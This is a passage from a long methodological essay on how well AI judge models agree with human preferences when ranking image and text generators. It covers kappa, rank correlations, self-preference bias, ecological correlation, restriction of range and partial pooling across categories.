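| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 | -0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 | -0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 | +0.19 |

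The first hypothesis was a numerical version of the common belief that judges agree poorly with people on single items (a median kappa below 0.6) but rank systems well (a median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22, below 0.6 as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis as a whole failed. Haiku and Flash-Lite fit the common belief quite well, and Luna doesn't fit it at all.

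Here, a tau of 0.67 differs from one of 0.89 by the order of only four pairs of systems. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and agreement as the real judges, but with randomly placed errors. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The rankings alone therefore can't show whether a judge's errors were random or systematic.

Their test of sample size gives better evidence. They took 23 pairings in which people had a clear preference, redrew 25, 50 or 100 battles many times, and recorded how many battles it took to get the human order at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 on 22 of the 23 pairings. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight, so these two judges were steadier than single voters. Luna did not reach 95% at any sample size on 16 pairings, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six. In some of these cases the judge favours the system people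 liked less, and in others its preference is too close to even to show reliably in 100 verdicts. They hypothesised that a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as people, and this held for every judge except Luna.

Han and Kim link this result to a proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that judge bias can distort a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate. So once a judge has seen a few dozen prompts per pair, choosing a different judge may matter more than adding prompts.

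A developer without human votes might check one judge's conclusions against those of a judge from another company. Han and Kim's second hypothesis was that conclusions confirmed this way would be right more often, and 90% were right, compared with 80% for single judges. But the gain came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairings and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 and shared their one mistake, so checking one against the other didn't remove it. In both cases the developer would see two judges agreeing and couldn't tell whether the second judge had filtered out mistakes or shared them.

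Averaging over judges removes only the errors that they don't share. On battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a response, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their errors were independent. This confirmed the fourth hypothesis, but an eccentric vote would also make all three judges look wrong at once, and with only one vote per battle, the data can't rule this out. A majority vote of all five judges reached a tau of 0.78, lower than either Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

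Several features of the study limit comparisons with AutoEval. The human ranking is uncertain, since only 23 of the 33 pairings had a significant winner, and that would lower even an excellent judge's tau. Luna ran with its reasoning off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether this caused its poor results. They also dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, after seeing the Claude judges' results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Still, all five judges judged the same battles with the same prompt, and only some produced a usable ranking.

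### Similar agreement, different rankings

A judge with higher per-item agreement is not always the better choice for a leaderboard. It would be, given enough prompts, if random errors were the only problem. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked twelve judge models by how often each matched human choices, and again by how well each reproduced a human ranking of systems. The two orders differed considerably even when both used the same prompts, systems and human labels. According to Han and Kim, *JuStRank*, a benchmark by Ariel Gera and colleagues (2025), compared 48 versions of judges with a human leaderboard and also found that a judge's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality on rankings.

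Gao and colleagues also looked at close systems, using only pairs that Arena's votes could separate. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, tau fell by about 25 points when they compared only systems within roughly 40 rating points of each other. At a 40-point gap, people prefer the better system in only 56% of comparisons, so a fairly small bias can cancel its advantage. AutoEval's accuracy at a 10-point gap is a large improvement on this, although the tests used different systems and measures.

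They also found that, on a fixed budget, judging more prompts gave a better ranking than making more comparisons on each prompt, as one would expect if errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated. How the scores were combined also mattered, particularly for weaker judges that gave everything nearly the same score. On one prompt set, averaging Llama 3.1 70B's scores gave a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the human ranking, while turning the same scores into wins and losses and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave 0.88. But for Mixtral on the other prompt set, plain averages did much better, at 0.67 compared with 0.27.

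Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, found a case where decent agreement goes with a poor ranking. On their platform, people submit a dataset and a question, and two AI agents each produce a full analysis, usually a report with charts and tables. Three judge models ruled on 500 of the comparisons. They matched the human choice in 66.2% to 67.2% of them, slightly more often than the 63.6% of the small image-editing judge that Li and colleagues validated. But that judge's rankings correlated with Arena's at 0.86, while the correlations for the twelve agents in *DSArena* were much lower:

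| Judge | Agreement with human choices | Spearman's rho with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

Part of the shortfall is probably noise. Each agent appears in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons, so the human ranking from this sample is rough too. The confidence interval for the 0.643 correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.89 by Fisher's approximation.

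Sun and colleagues also found that the judges and the users favored different qualities in a report. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges more often chose the agent that had made more tool calls and generated more files. In 37 comparisons, the judges rated one report more correct and the other better illustrated. The judges chose the report they had rated more correct in 68% to 78% of these cases, and users chose it in 41%. An agent that draws many charts will therefore rank lower with these judges than with users, however many reports the judges read. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the ranking, since a company might reasonably want the more correct analysis to win.

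In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on system-level correlations alone. They cite what looks like an extreme example, a chatbot metric with a Spearman correlation of 1 at the system level but agreement of only 0.12 to 0.61 on single labels.

The example is weaker than it sounds. The original paper, *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), reports correlations with people's ratings of single replies, not rates of agreement, and the range appears to come from those correlations. For overall quality, USR's correlation was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.47 on the other. The perfect correlations across systems rest on five sources of replies in the first dataset and four in the second. One source in each was a human writer, whom the raters placed far ahead. If a metric ranks the human first, a random order of the rest has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the raters'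 order in the first dataset and a 1 in 6 chance in the second.

In the first dataset, the other four sources were one chatbot with different settings for choosing words. Two of them had average human ratings of 2.40 and 2.39 out of 5. USR ranked even these two in the same order as the human raters did, but a new set of conversations could easily reverse that order. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves advised against using USR to claim that one system is better than another.

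### Judges that prefer their own answers

The most documented systematic error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026), Arena reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, a rate 70% higher would be 68%. According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 English text battles from 2026, and most favoured responses from sibling models as well as their own. The judges also agreed with each other far more than with the voters. When all twelve chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

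Even a small preference can change the order of a leaderboard. Near an even split, winning one percentage point more often raises a system's rating by about seven points. On Arena's art leaderboard in November, four rating points separated the top two systems.

A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mostly on subjective tasks, where it's hard to tell bias from a preference for better answers. Arena's study helps by comparing models with human voters, who would also choose the better answers more often. But this comparison still counts every difference in taste between the model and the voters as bias. A model that writes in a style it rates highly will prefer its own answers even without recognising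 them as its own.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't involve its own answers. More capable models weren't reliably less biased, and in some analyses they were more biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

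However, the "equal" pairs are only approximately equal. The two scoring models' marks had a correlation of 0.66, and on deliberately difficult cases, their sorting of pairs as equal or unequal matched human experts' 79.8% of the time.

Some apparent self-preference may arise because a judge that answered a question wrongly may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) estimate that accounting for this could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference in four models that revised texts to meet verifiable instructions. The size of the bias may therefore depend on how subjective the task is. That would be a concern for judges of image quality, but the evidence so far is mostly about text.

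Han and Kim's results show why a judge's bias towards its own company's systems doesn't always spoil the ranking. They measure how much more a judge favours each company's systems than voters did. Flash-Lite, a Google model, had the strongest preference for its own company's systems but still tied for the best tau. Voters ranked Google's two systems first and fourth, so giving them extra credit mostly moved the ranking closer to theirs. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, which voters ranked in the last three places, and both judges moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh to fourth. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI but gave Anthropic's systems far more credit than voters did, and its ranking was harmed most.

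Some of Flash-Lite's apparent favouritism towards Google's systems may not be bias. Those systems were among the leaders, and a judge that is steadier than single voters will give leading systems more lopsided wins than the voters did. But if some of the favouritism is real, Flash-Lite's tau of 0.89 depends partly on which companies were ahead in 2025, and the same judge could do much worse on a set of systems led by Anthropic's. Similarly, the judge on the pixel-art leaderboard ranked itself first, but people ranked it first too, so we can't tell from its position whether it favours its own drawings.

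Systems can also acquire a judge's preferences. Dietz and colleagues showed this with Umbrela, an AI judge that grades how relevant a text is to a search query. On the 60 best search systems from a 2024 competition, Umbrela's ranking and the human one had a tau of 0.84. They then reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades. Human assessors rated the new results higher, but when Umbrela judged the new versions, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades.

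The same problem arises when an image generator produces eight pictures, shows the one a reward model scores highest, and is later ranked by that reward model. It also arises when developers train a generator on the judge's scores. A correlation measured before the generators started using the judge is little evidence of how well it will rank them afterwards. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. Some bias may still remain, because different models share much of their training data. The researchers therefore consider a majority vote among several judges more robust, provided that it excludes any judge related to the system being ranked.

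## Agreement within categories

A judge can also get a high correlation by telling apart categories that differ a lot in quality. Image generators, for example, usually do better at landscapes than at screenshots full of text. A judge that has learned only this will rank a mixed collection fairly well, but it won't help anyone choose between two screenshots.

### Splitting the correlation

Suppose people rank twelve images, and the four landscapes come first, then the four portraits, then the four posters. A judge puts the three categories in the same order but reverses the order inside each one:

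| Category | Human ranks | Judge's ranks | Rho within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | -1 |
| Portraits | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | -1 |
| Posters | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | -1 |

Over all twelve images, Spearman's rho is 0.79. Kendall's tau is 0.45 because, of the 66 pairs of images, the judge gets the 48 from different categories right and the 18 from the same category wrong.

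The covariance, which is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means, shows where the 0.79 comes from. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{cov}(x, y) = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}(\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y}) + \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\text{cov}_c(x, y).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of items in category $c$, $\bar{x}_c$ and $\bar{y}_c$ are the category's average human and judge scores, and $\text{cov}_c$ is the covariance within it. The first sum is the between-category part and the second is the within-category part. For the ranks of the twelve images, the between part is 10.67 and the within part is -1.25. Their total, 9.42, divided by the variance of the ranks, 11.92, gives a correlation of 0.79. A judge with a perfect order within each category would get 1.00, and one with a random order would get about 0.90 on average. The worst possible order within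 categories lowers the correlation by only 0.21.

A judge that only recognised each image's category, and gave all four images in a category the same score, would reach an overall rho of 0.95. Overall rho can also understate how useful a judge is. A judge that ordered the images perfectly within each category but ranked the categories in reverse would have an overall rho of -0.79, although it would be ideal for someone who only compares posters.

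Translation researchers have built metrics to expose this problem. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three "sentinel" metrics from the 2024 WMT competition, one of which uses only the source text. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it can't distinguish good translations from bad ones, but it can learn which passages are hard to translate. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), the sentinels showed that some ways of grouping scores may treat metrics unfairly. The equivalent for images would be a model that scores pictures from the prompt alone.

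*Ties Matter* (2023) describes three ways to group the scores: pool every output into one correlation, compute a correlation for each source text across systems and average the results, or compute one for each system across source texts and average those. Only the second removes differences in difficulty between source texts, so a metric cannot score well under it by using the source text alone. The 0.557 that Hong and colleagues report for pixel art is a correlation of this second kind.

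*TIQA* (2026), a study of text in generated images, reports a similar split, but between two human ratings rather than between a judge and people. Ten generators each made five images for each of 30 prompts, and people rated all 1,500 images for overall quality and for text quality. The pooled Spearman correlation between the two ratings is about 0.78. The correlation is nearly perfect between the generators' averages, but it averages only 0.51 ± 0.43 among the five images that one generator made for one prompt. With only five images per set, chance alone could produce most of that spread.

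### Robinson and Simpson

The sociologist W. S. Robinson described a related problem in 1950. In data from the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of -0.53. Among individuals, the foreign-born were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. Immigrants tended to settle in states where most native-born residents were literate. Robinson called a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation, and warned against using it to draw conclusions about individuals. For the twelve images, the ecological correlation between the three category averages is 1. System-level correlations are also ecological, because they treat each system's outputs as a group.

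Simpson's paradox occurs when the correlation over all individual items runs in the opposite direction to the correlations inside subgroups, as with the twelve images. An ecological correlation, which is calculated from group averages, can mislead without any reversal. The pixel-art judge's correlations of 0.958 across systems and 0.557 within tasks are both positive, but the first is a poor guide to the second.

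*De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes two forms of Simpson's paradox. In the first, every subgroup shows a trend opposite to the overall one. In the second, only some subgroups do. A real judge is unlikely to reverse the overall trend in every category, so the second form is the more realistic concern.

### An exam in three subjects

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven multimodal models the questions from Japan's 2022 national assessment for ninth-grade students, including the diagrams. Two of the researchers marked the open-ended answers, and GPT-4o marked the same answers as a judge, so each model has a human score and a judge's score in each subject.

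| Subject | Open-ended questions | Range of human scores | Pearson's r, all 11 models | Pearson's r without the two open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 30% to 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 30% to 90% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Japanese | 4 | 0% to 37.5% | about 0 | -0.60 |

Takami and colleagues report the correlations only by subject. Pooling all 33 pairs of scores from their results gives an r of 0.84, and two thirds of the covariance comes from differences between the subjects. Both the researchers and the judge gave the models low marks in Japanese and higher ones in science and mathematics. Subtracting each subject's average lowers the correlation to 0.64. There is no evidence that the judge can rank models well in Japanese, but a reader who saw only the 0.84 would expect it to.

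There is also little evidence that the judge's rankings can't stand in for human rankings in Japanese. Without the open-weight models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have human scores of 37.5% and the other seven models all have 25%. With four questions and two raters, that difference comes from one answer from each of the two higher-scoring models, which one rater accepted and the other didn't. The judge gave both models zero, which is enough to produce the correlation of -0.60. If the stricter rater's marks had counted for those two answers, all nine models would have had the same human score and no correlation could have been computed. Takami and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of scores and the use of only four questions, and they advise people to check the judge's marks in Japanese.

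### GenArena at three levels

*GenArena*, the image-editing benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests one method of judging on single pairs, on a whole leaderboard and on separate kinds of editing. For single pairs, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL 8B with separate scores and with direct comparisons on five sets of human choices:

| Task and dataset | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
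| Image generation, GenAI-Bench | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| Image editing, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Video, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Direct comparison helps on all five, by 4.5 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the largest gain, on EditScore-Bench, comes from how Li and colleagues count ties. The model gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and each tie counted as a mistake. Breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy from 58.3% to about 70% and reduced the gain to about 14 points. Li and colleagues describe the advantage as universal, but one fine-tuned judge in their results did slightly worse with direct comparison on EditScore-Bench, at 73.3% compared with 75.0%.

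At the leaderboard level, direct comparisons gave a correlation of 0.86 with Arena's ranking, while separate scores gave 0.36. Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven image editors, the direct comparisons order 18 as Arena's voters do, and the separate scores order 12. But the two formats also used different judges. GPT-4.1 produced the separate scores, most of which Li and colleagues took from other papers, while Qwen3-VL 8B made the direct comparisons. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 0.36 to 0.86 is due to the format. The results on single pairs are better evidence that the format matters, because they keep the judge fixed.

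The final leaderboard, judged by a larger Qwen3-VL model, has separate rankings for basic edits, reasoning edits and multi-reference edits, which combine several source images. A reasoning edit requires the generator to infer what to change, for example to make a picture look like a scene from the 1920s. The correlations are all with Arena's single general ranking:

| Category | Systems compared | Spearman's rho | Approximate 95% interval | Rho without GPT Image 1 | Agreement on single pairs |
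|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.96 | 68.1% |
| Reasoning | 11 | 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.95 | 0.99 | 70.8% |
| Multi-reference | 9 | 0.50 | -0.25 to 0.87 | 0.79 | 66.3% |

The intervals, which use Fisher's approximation, overlap almost completely. GPT Image 1 also has a large effect on the correlations. Arena's voters placed it ninth of eleven, while the judge placed it third for reasoning edits and second of nine for multi-reference edits. Without it, multi-reference edits still have the lowest correlation, but the judge agrees with Arena slightly better on reasoning edits than on basic ones, so the apparent decline from basic to reasoning edits depends on this one system. That doesn't justify leaving it out of the published figures, since the judge may be failing to detect a flaw that voters dislike.

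Agreement on single pairs barely changes between categories. These figures compare the judge with people who judged the same kinds of edits, so they test it more directly than a comparison with Arena's general ranking does. They give some support to Li and colleagues' explanation that the 0.50 reflects Arena's simpler requests and that the judge is not much worse at composition.

Judges with equal agreement can produce very different rankings, so the agreement rates don't settle the question. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all picked the human winner in exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in whether their mistakes fell on systems close in strength or far apart. Judges that made more of their mistakes on systems far apart produced rankings that matched the human one less well, even though they made fewer mistakes on close pairs. The *GenArena* judge could be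 making more mistakes of this kind on multi-reference edits. Comparing its ranking with one based on human votes for those edits alone would show whether it is.

### Criteria and impressions

Some studies split a judge's results by the quality being judged instead of by the type of image. For *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the images on four criteria. The images came from 14 systems and covered six kinds of generation and editing. To compare the judge with people fairly, the researchers correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then correlated the judge's ratings with that same average.

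| Criterion | Judge and people, rho | One person and the others, rho | Judge's average minus people's (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 | -0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.62 | 0.55 | -0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.50 | -0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.59 | 0.64 | +0.06 |

The judge's correlation with human ratings is lowest on coherence, but people also agree least with each other there, and the judge tracks their average better than a single person does. The judge does worse than a single person only on artifacts, such as garbled text and extra limbs, where its correlation is 0.57 and a person's is 0.59. It also gives higher marks on that criterion than people do, so it is probably missing flaws that they notice. The small difference in correlation therefore understates the risk for a developer who wants to catch malformed hands.

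In *UrbanAlign*, the differences between categories are wider. GPT-4o matched the human choice in 61.9% of pairs when asked which of two street photographs looked safer, but in 48.7%, slightly below chance, when asked which looked more boring. In a more elaborate procedure, the model scored each street on several features, such as lighting and activity. Simply combining those scores gave 68.4% agreement for safety but 38.9% for boredom, where Cohen's kappa was -0.22, so the resulting choices tended to go against people's. Perhaps some features that raise a street's score also make it less boring.

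The researchers then fitted the feature weights to human choices in each category. Agreement rose to 81.6% for safety and 70.2% for boredom. The model can therefore be useful in both categories, but only with human labels from each. Average agreement across all six categories rose from 55.9% to 72.2%, which hides the fact that the gain for boredom was more than twice the gain for safety.

Another complication is that people may care little about the quality that a judge assesses best. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on six attributes and overall, using a five-point scale. GPT-4o was the best general-purpose model they tested:

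| Attribute | Cohen's kappa | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Requested objects present | 0.229 | 0.501 |
| Anatomy | 0.152 | 0.398 |
| Composition | 0.147 | 0.467 |
| Aesthetics | 0.127 | 0.376 |
| Artifacts | 0.117 | 0.349 |
| Style | 0.110 | 0.337 |
| Overall | 0.176 | 0.461 |

GPT-4o agreed with people most about whether the requested objects were present, the attribute least related to the human raters' overall preference. It agreed with them much less about aesthetics, which was closely related to their overall preference. An unweighted average of agreement over the six attributes would count these two equally.

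The kappa values are low partly because only one person rated each pair, so the researchers couldn't average out eccentric ratings. Their version of kappa also requires an exact match on the five-point scale. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Anatomy ranks above composition by kappa but below it by Pearson's r, so I wouldn't read much into the ranking below first place.

### A narrow range of quality

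A category can have a low correlation simply because its items are all about equally good, as probably happened with the coherence scores that Ning and colleagues report. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose the correlation is $r$ in a varied collection, and the human scores in a narrower category have $u$ times the standard deviation. If the relationship is linear and the judge's errors are equally large in both, the correlation in the category is

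$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

*ImagenWorld* gives an example, with systems as the groups. For images generated from text alone, the judge's rho with people is 0.79 on pictures by SDXL, an older open model, and 0.39 on those by GPT-Image-1, the better generator. SDXL's human scores vary by 0.25 around their average and GPT-Image-1's by only 0.10, so $u$ is 0.4. With that value, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.46 for GPT-Image-1 even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. This suggests that the narrow range explains most of the drop, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Human raters also agreed less about GPT-Image-1's pictures, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.52, compared with 0.75 for SDXL's. Across all six tasks, the judge's correlation was lowest, or tied for lowest, on GPT-Image-1.

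*Beyond Correlation* (2024) found the same effect in automatic measures of speech quality. When the recordings were divided into two or four bands by human rating, both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients within the bands differed markedly from those for the whole dataset.

Because of restriction of range, a low correlation doesn't show that the judge is worse, but it may still be the relevant figure. Someone who uses a judge to pick the best of eight pictures by GPT-Image-1 needs it to rank pictures within that narrow range. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* makes the same argument about comparing systems. It looked only at pairs of systems with the small score differences that researchers usually report, and estimated that the correlation between the summary metric ROUGE and human judgments was near zero.

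Narrowing the range mostly lowered the correlation for translation metrics, but it doesn't always do so. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) ran a similar test on summaries, and on one dataset several metrics correlated better with human scores when only the best systems were included. To tell whether a low correlation comes from a narrow range or worse judging, researchers can report the spread of human scores in each category and the limits of agreement.

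### Few systems and many categories

Splitting the data also makes chance findings more likely. Suppose a judge's true correlation is 0.85 in each of eight categories, and researchers estimate it from eleven systems in each. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the eight estimates will typically be about 0.64 and the highest about 0.94. Researchers could easily mistake the lowest-scoring category for a weakness and the highest-scoring one for a strength. If they test each category for a difference from the average at the usual 5% level, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one difference where none exists.

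The same caution applies to choosing a different judge for each category. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic metrics on eight categories of text-to-image prompts and found that none was best in every category. For example, one led on colour and another on shape and texture. Some of these differences are surely real, because the metrics work in different ways. But when several metrics are nearly equal, chance alone will produce different winners in different categories. A researcher who picks the best metric for each category should test the choice on new data, as *UrbanAlign* did by choosing its settings on one set of pairs and reporting results on another.

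A pattern is more convincing when several models show it. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) tested five multimodal embedding models, which turn words and images into lists of numbers so that software can measure their similarity. People saw two pairs of items and chose the pair whose items were more alike. All five models agreed with people most often when the items were images (58.5% to 63.5%), less often when each pair combined an image with a word (51.5% to 56.1%), and least often when all the items were words. The overall averages, between 52.2% and 56.5%, don't show this order.

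Even so, this is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be. Four of the models are versions of the same design, CLIP, and all five were tested on the same comparisons, only 100 for images and 100 for words. People also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.056 on comparisons that exactly two people had judged.

Confidence intervals make it harder to read too much into results split by category, provided they cover the right uncertainty. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for images with long texts, compares human and automatic rankings of nine generators separately in each language. It resamples only the 50 prompts for each language, so its intervals omit the uncertainty from the choice of generators.

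Partial pooling uses the other categories to steady each estimate. It combines a category's own result with the average over all categories, and relies more on the average when the category has little data. For correlations, the calculation works on Fisher's scale, $z = \frac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, where the sampling variance is about $1/(n-3)$ for $n$ systems. The adjusted value for category $c$ is

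$$z_c^{*} = w_c z_c + (1 - w_c)\bar{z}, \qquad w_c = \frac{v}{v + 1/(n_c - 3)}.$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average over categories, and $v$ is the variance of the true values between categories. Researchers estimate $v$ from how much the observed values vary beyond what chance would explain.

For the three *GenArena* categories, a standard estimate of $v$ is only 0.01, so the adjusted correlations are almost equal. For the Japanese exam it is 0.41, and the differences mostly survive:

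| Category | Observed correlation | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic edits | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning edits | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Multi-reference edits | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Science | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | about 0 | 0.17 |

Three categories are too few to estimate $v$ reliably, and the formula treats them as independent although mostly the same systems appear in each. The formula also doesn't account for the Japanese scores being based on only four questions, so it moved that estimate too little towards the average. The method works much better with dozens of categories.

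Partial pooling can also hide a category where the judge is bad. The 0.76 for multi-reference edits comes almost entirely from the other two categories, so it is not good evidence that the judge ranks composed images well. If that category matters, it needs more human labels. For a correlation between rankings, that means testing more systems, which may not exist. Agreement on single pairs is easier to estimate precisely. At 70% agreement, 83 labelled pairs give a margin of about ±10 percentage points, and 400 reduce it to about ±4.5.

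## Agreement on single items

Whether 70% agreement is good depends on what counts as agreeing. Researchers differ in how they measure agreement on single items, how they treat ties, and whether they show the judge each pair in one order or both.

### Four measures

Suppose four generators each make an image for the same prompt, and people and a judge both rank the four images. Four measures can compare the rankings:

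- Pairwise accuracy is the share of the six pairs in which the judge prefers the same image as people do.
- The same-winner rate is the share of prompts on which the judge and people put the same image first.
- The exact-ranking rate is the share of prompts on which the two rankings are identical.
- The average rank correlation is Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, computed for each prompt and then averaged over the prompts.

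A judge that guesses gets 50% of the pairs right, finds the winner on 25% of prompts and produces the exact ranking on 4.2%, because four images have 24 possible orders. Its average correlation is 0. Two imaginary judges that are better than guessing show how differently the measures can behave:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Same winner | Exact ranking | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 4.2% | 0 |
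| Swaps two neighbouring images, at random, on every prompt | 83% | 67% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Ranks two thirds of prompts perfectly and guesses on the rest | 83% | 75% | 68% | 0.67 |

The last two judges have the same pairwise accuracy and average tau, although only one of them ever produces the right order. The same-winner rate is the relevant figure for someone who wants a judge to pick the best of four pictures.

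A random guess among $n$ images has a $1/n$ chance of picking the winner and a $1/n!$ chance of giving the exact order, so guessing succeeds less often on longer lists. *RubricRM* (2026), a judge model that writes its own criteria for each prompt, averages 46.4% on a test with lists of two, three and four edited images. If only the complete order counts as correct, guessing would average 23.6% on this test, so the model's score is above chance even though it is below 50%. *CheckDistill* (2026), which trains another judge of image edits, also averages ranking accuracy over three settings, and a reader needs the separate results to see how far each one is above chance.

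Pairwise accuracy also depends on how researchers average over prompts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes it within each prompt before averaging. Pooling all the pairs instead would give a prompt with twelve outputs (66 pairs) eleven times the weight of a prompt with four (6 pairs).

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with this formula:

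$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters chose labels independently, with each rater using every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In the example of the three imaginary judges from the discussion of averaging, people preferred generator A on 60 of 100 prompts, and judge 1 chose A on 56. By chance, the people and judge 1 would both choose A on 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6% of the prompts and both choose B on 0.40 × 0.44 = 17.6%, so they would agree on 51.2%.

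| Judge | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, which keeps the human order | 80% | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Judge 2, which reverses it | 80% | 48.0% | 0.62 |
| Judge 3, which gets the ranking right through unrelated choices | 52% | 52.0% | 0 |

Kappa reveals the problem with Judge 3, but it is slightly higher for Judge 2, which reverses the ranking, than for the judge that keeps it. All of Judge 2's errors favour B, so it uses the labels in different proportions from people. This lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa for the same 80% observed agreement.

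Skewed labels lower kappa even when the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge is wrong on one pair in ten, whichever image people preferred. If people prefer the left image in half of the pairs, kappa is 0.80. If they prefer it in 90% of the pairs, chance agreement rises to 75.6% and kappa falls to 0.59. This drop is reasonable, because a judge that always picks the left image would also reach 90% agreement on those pairs, with a kappa of 0. But it means that kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels aren't directly comparable.

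Placing the better item on a random side removes this kind of skew. The original version of RewardBench, a benchmark of text answers, always puts the better answer first. With those labels, any judge that made even one mistake would have a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) randomised the positions and found kappas of 0.62 to 0.90.

Their study is the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa, covering 21 text-judging models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the models agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each model's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The average drop was 23.7 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct, and 10.2 points on RewardBench.

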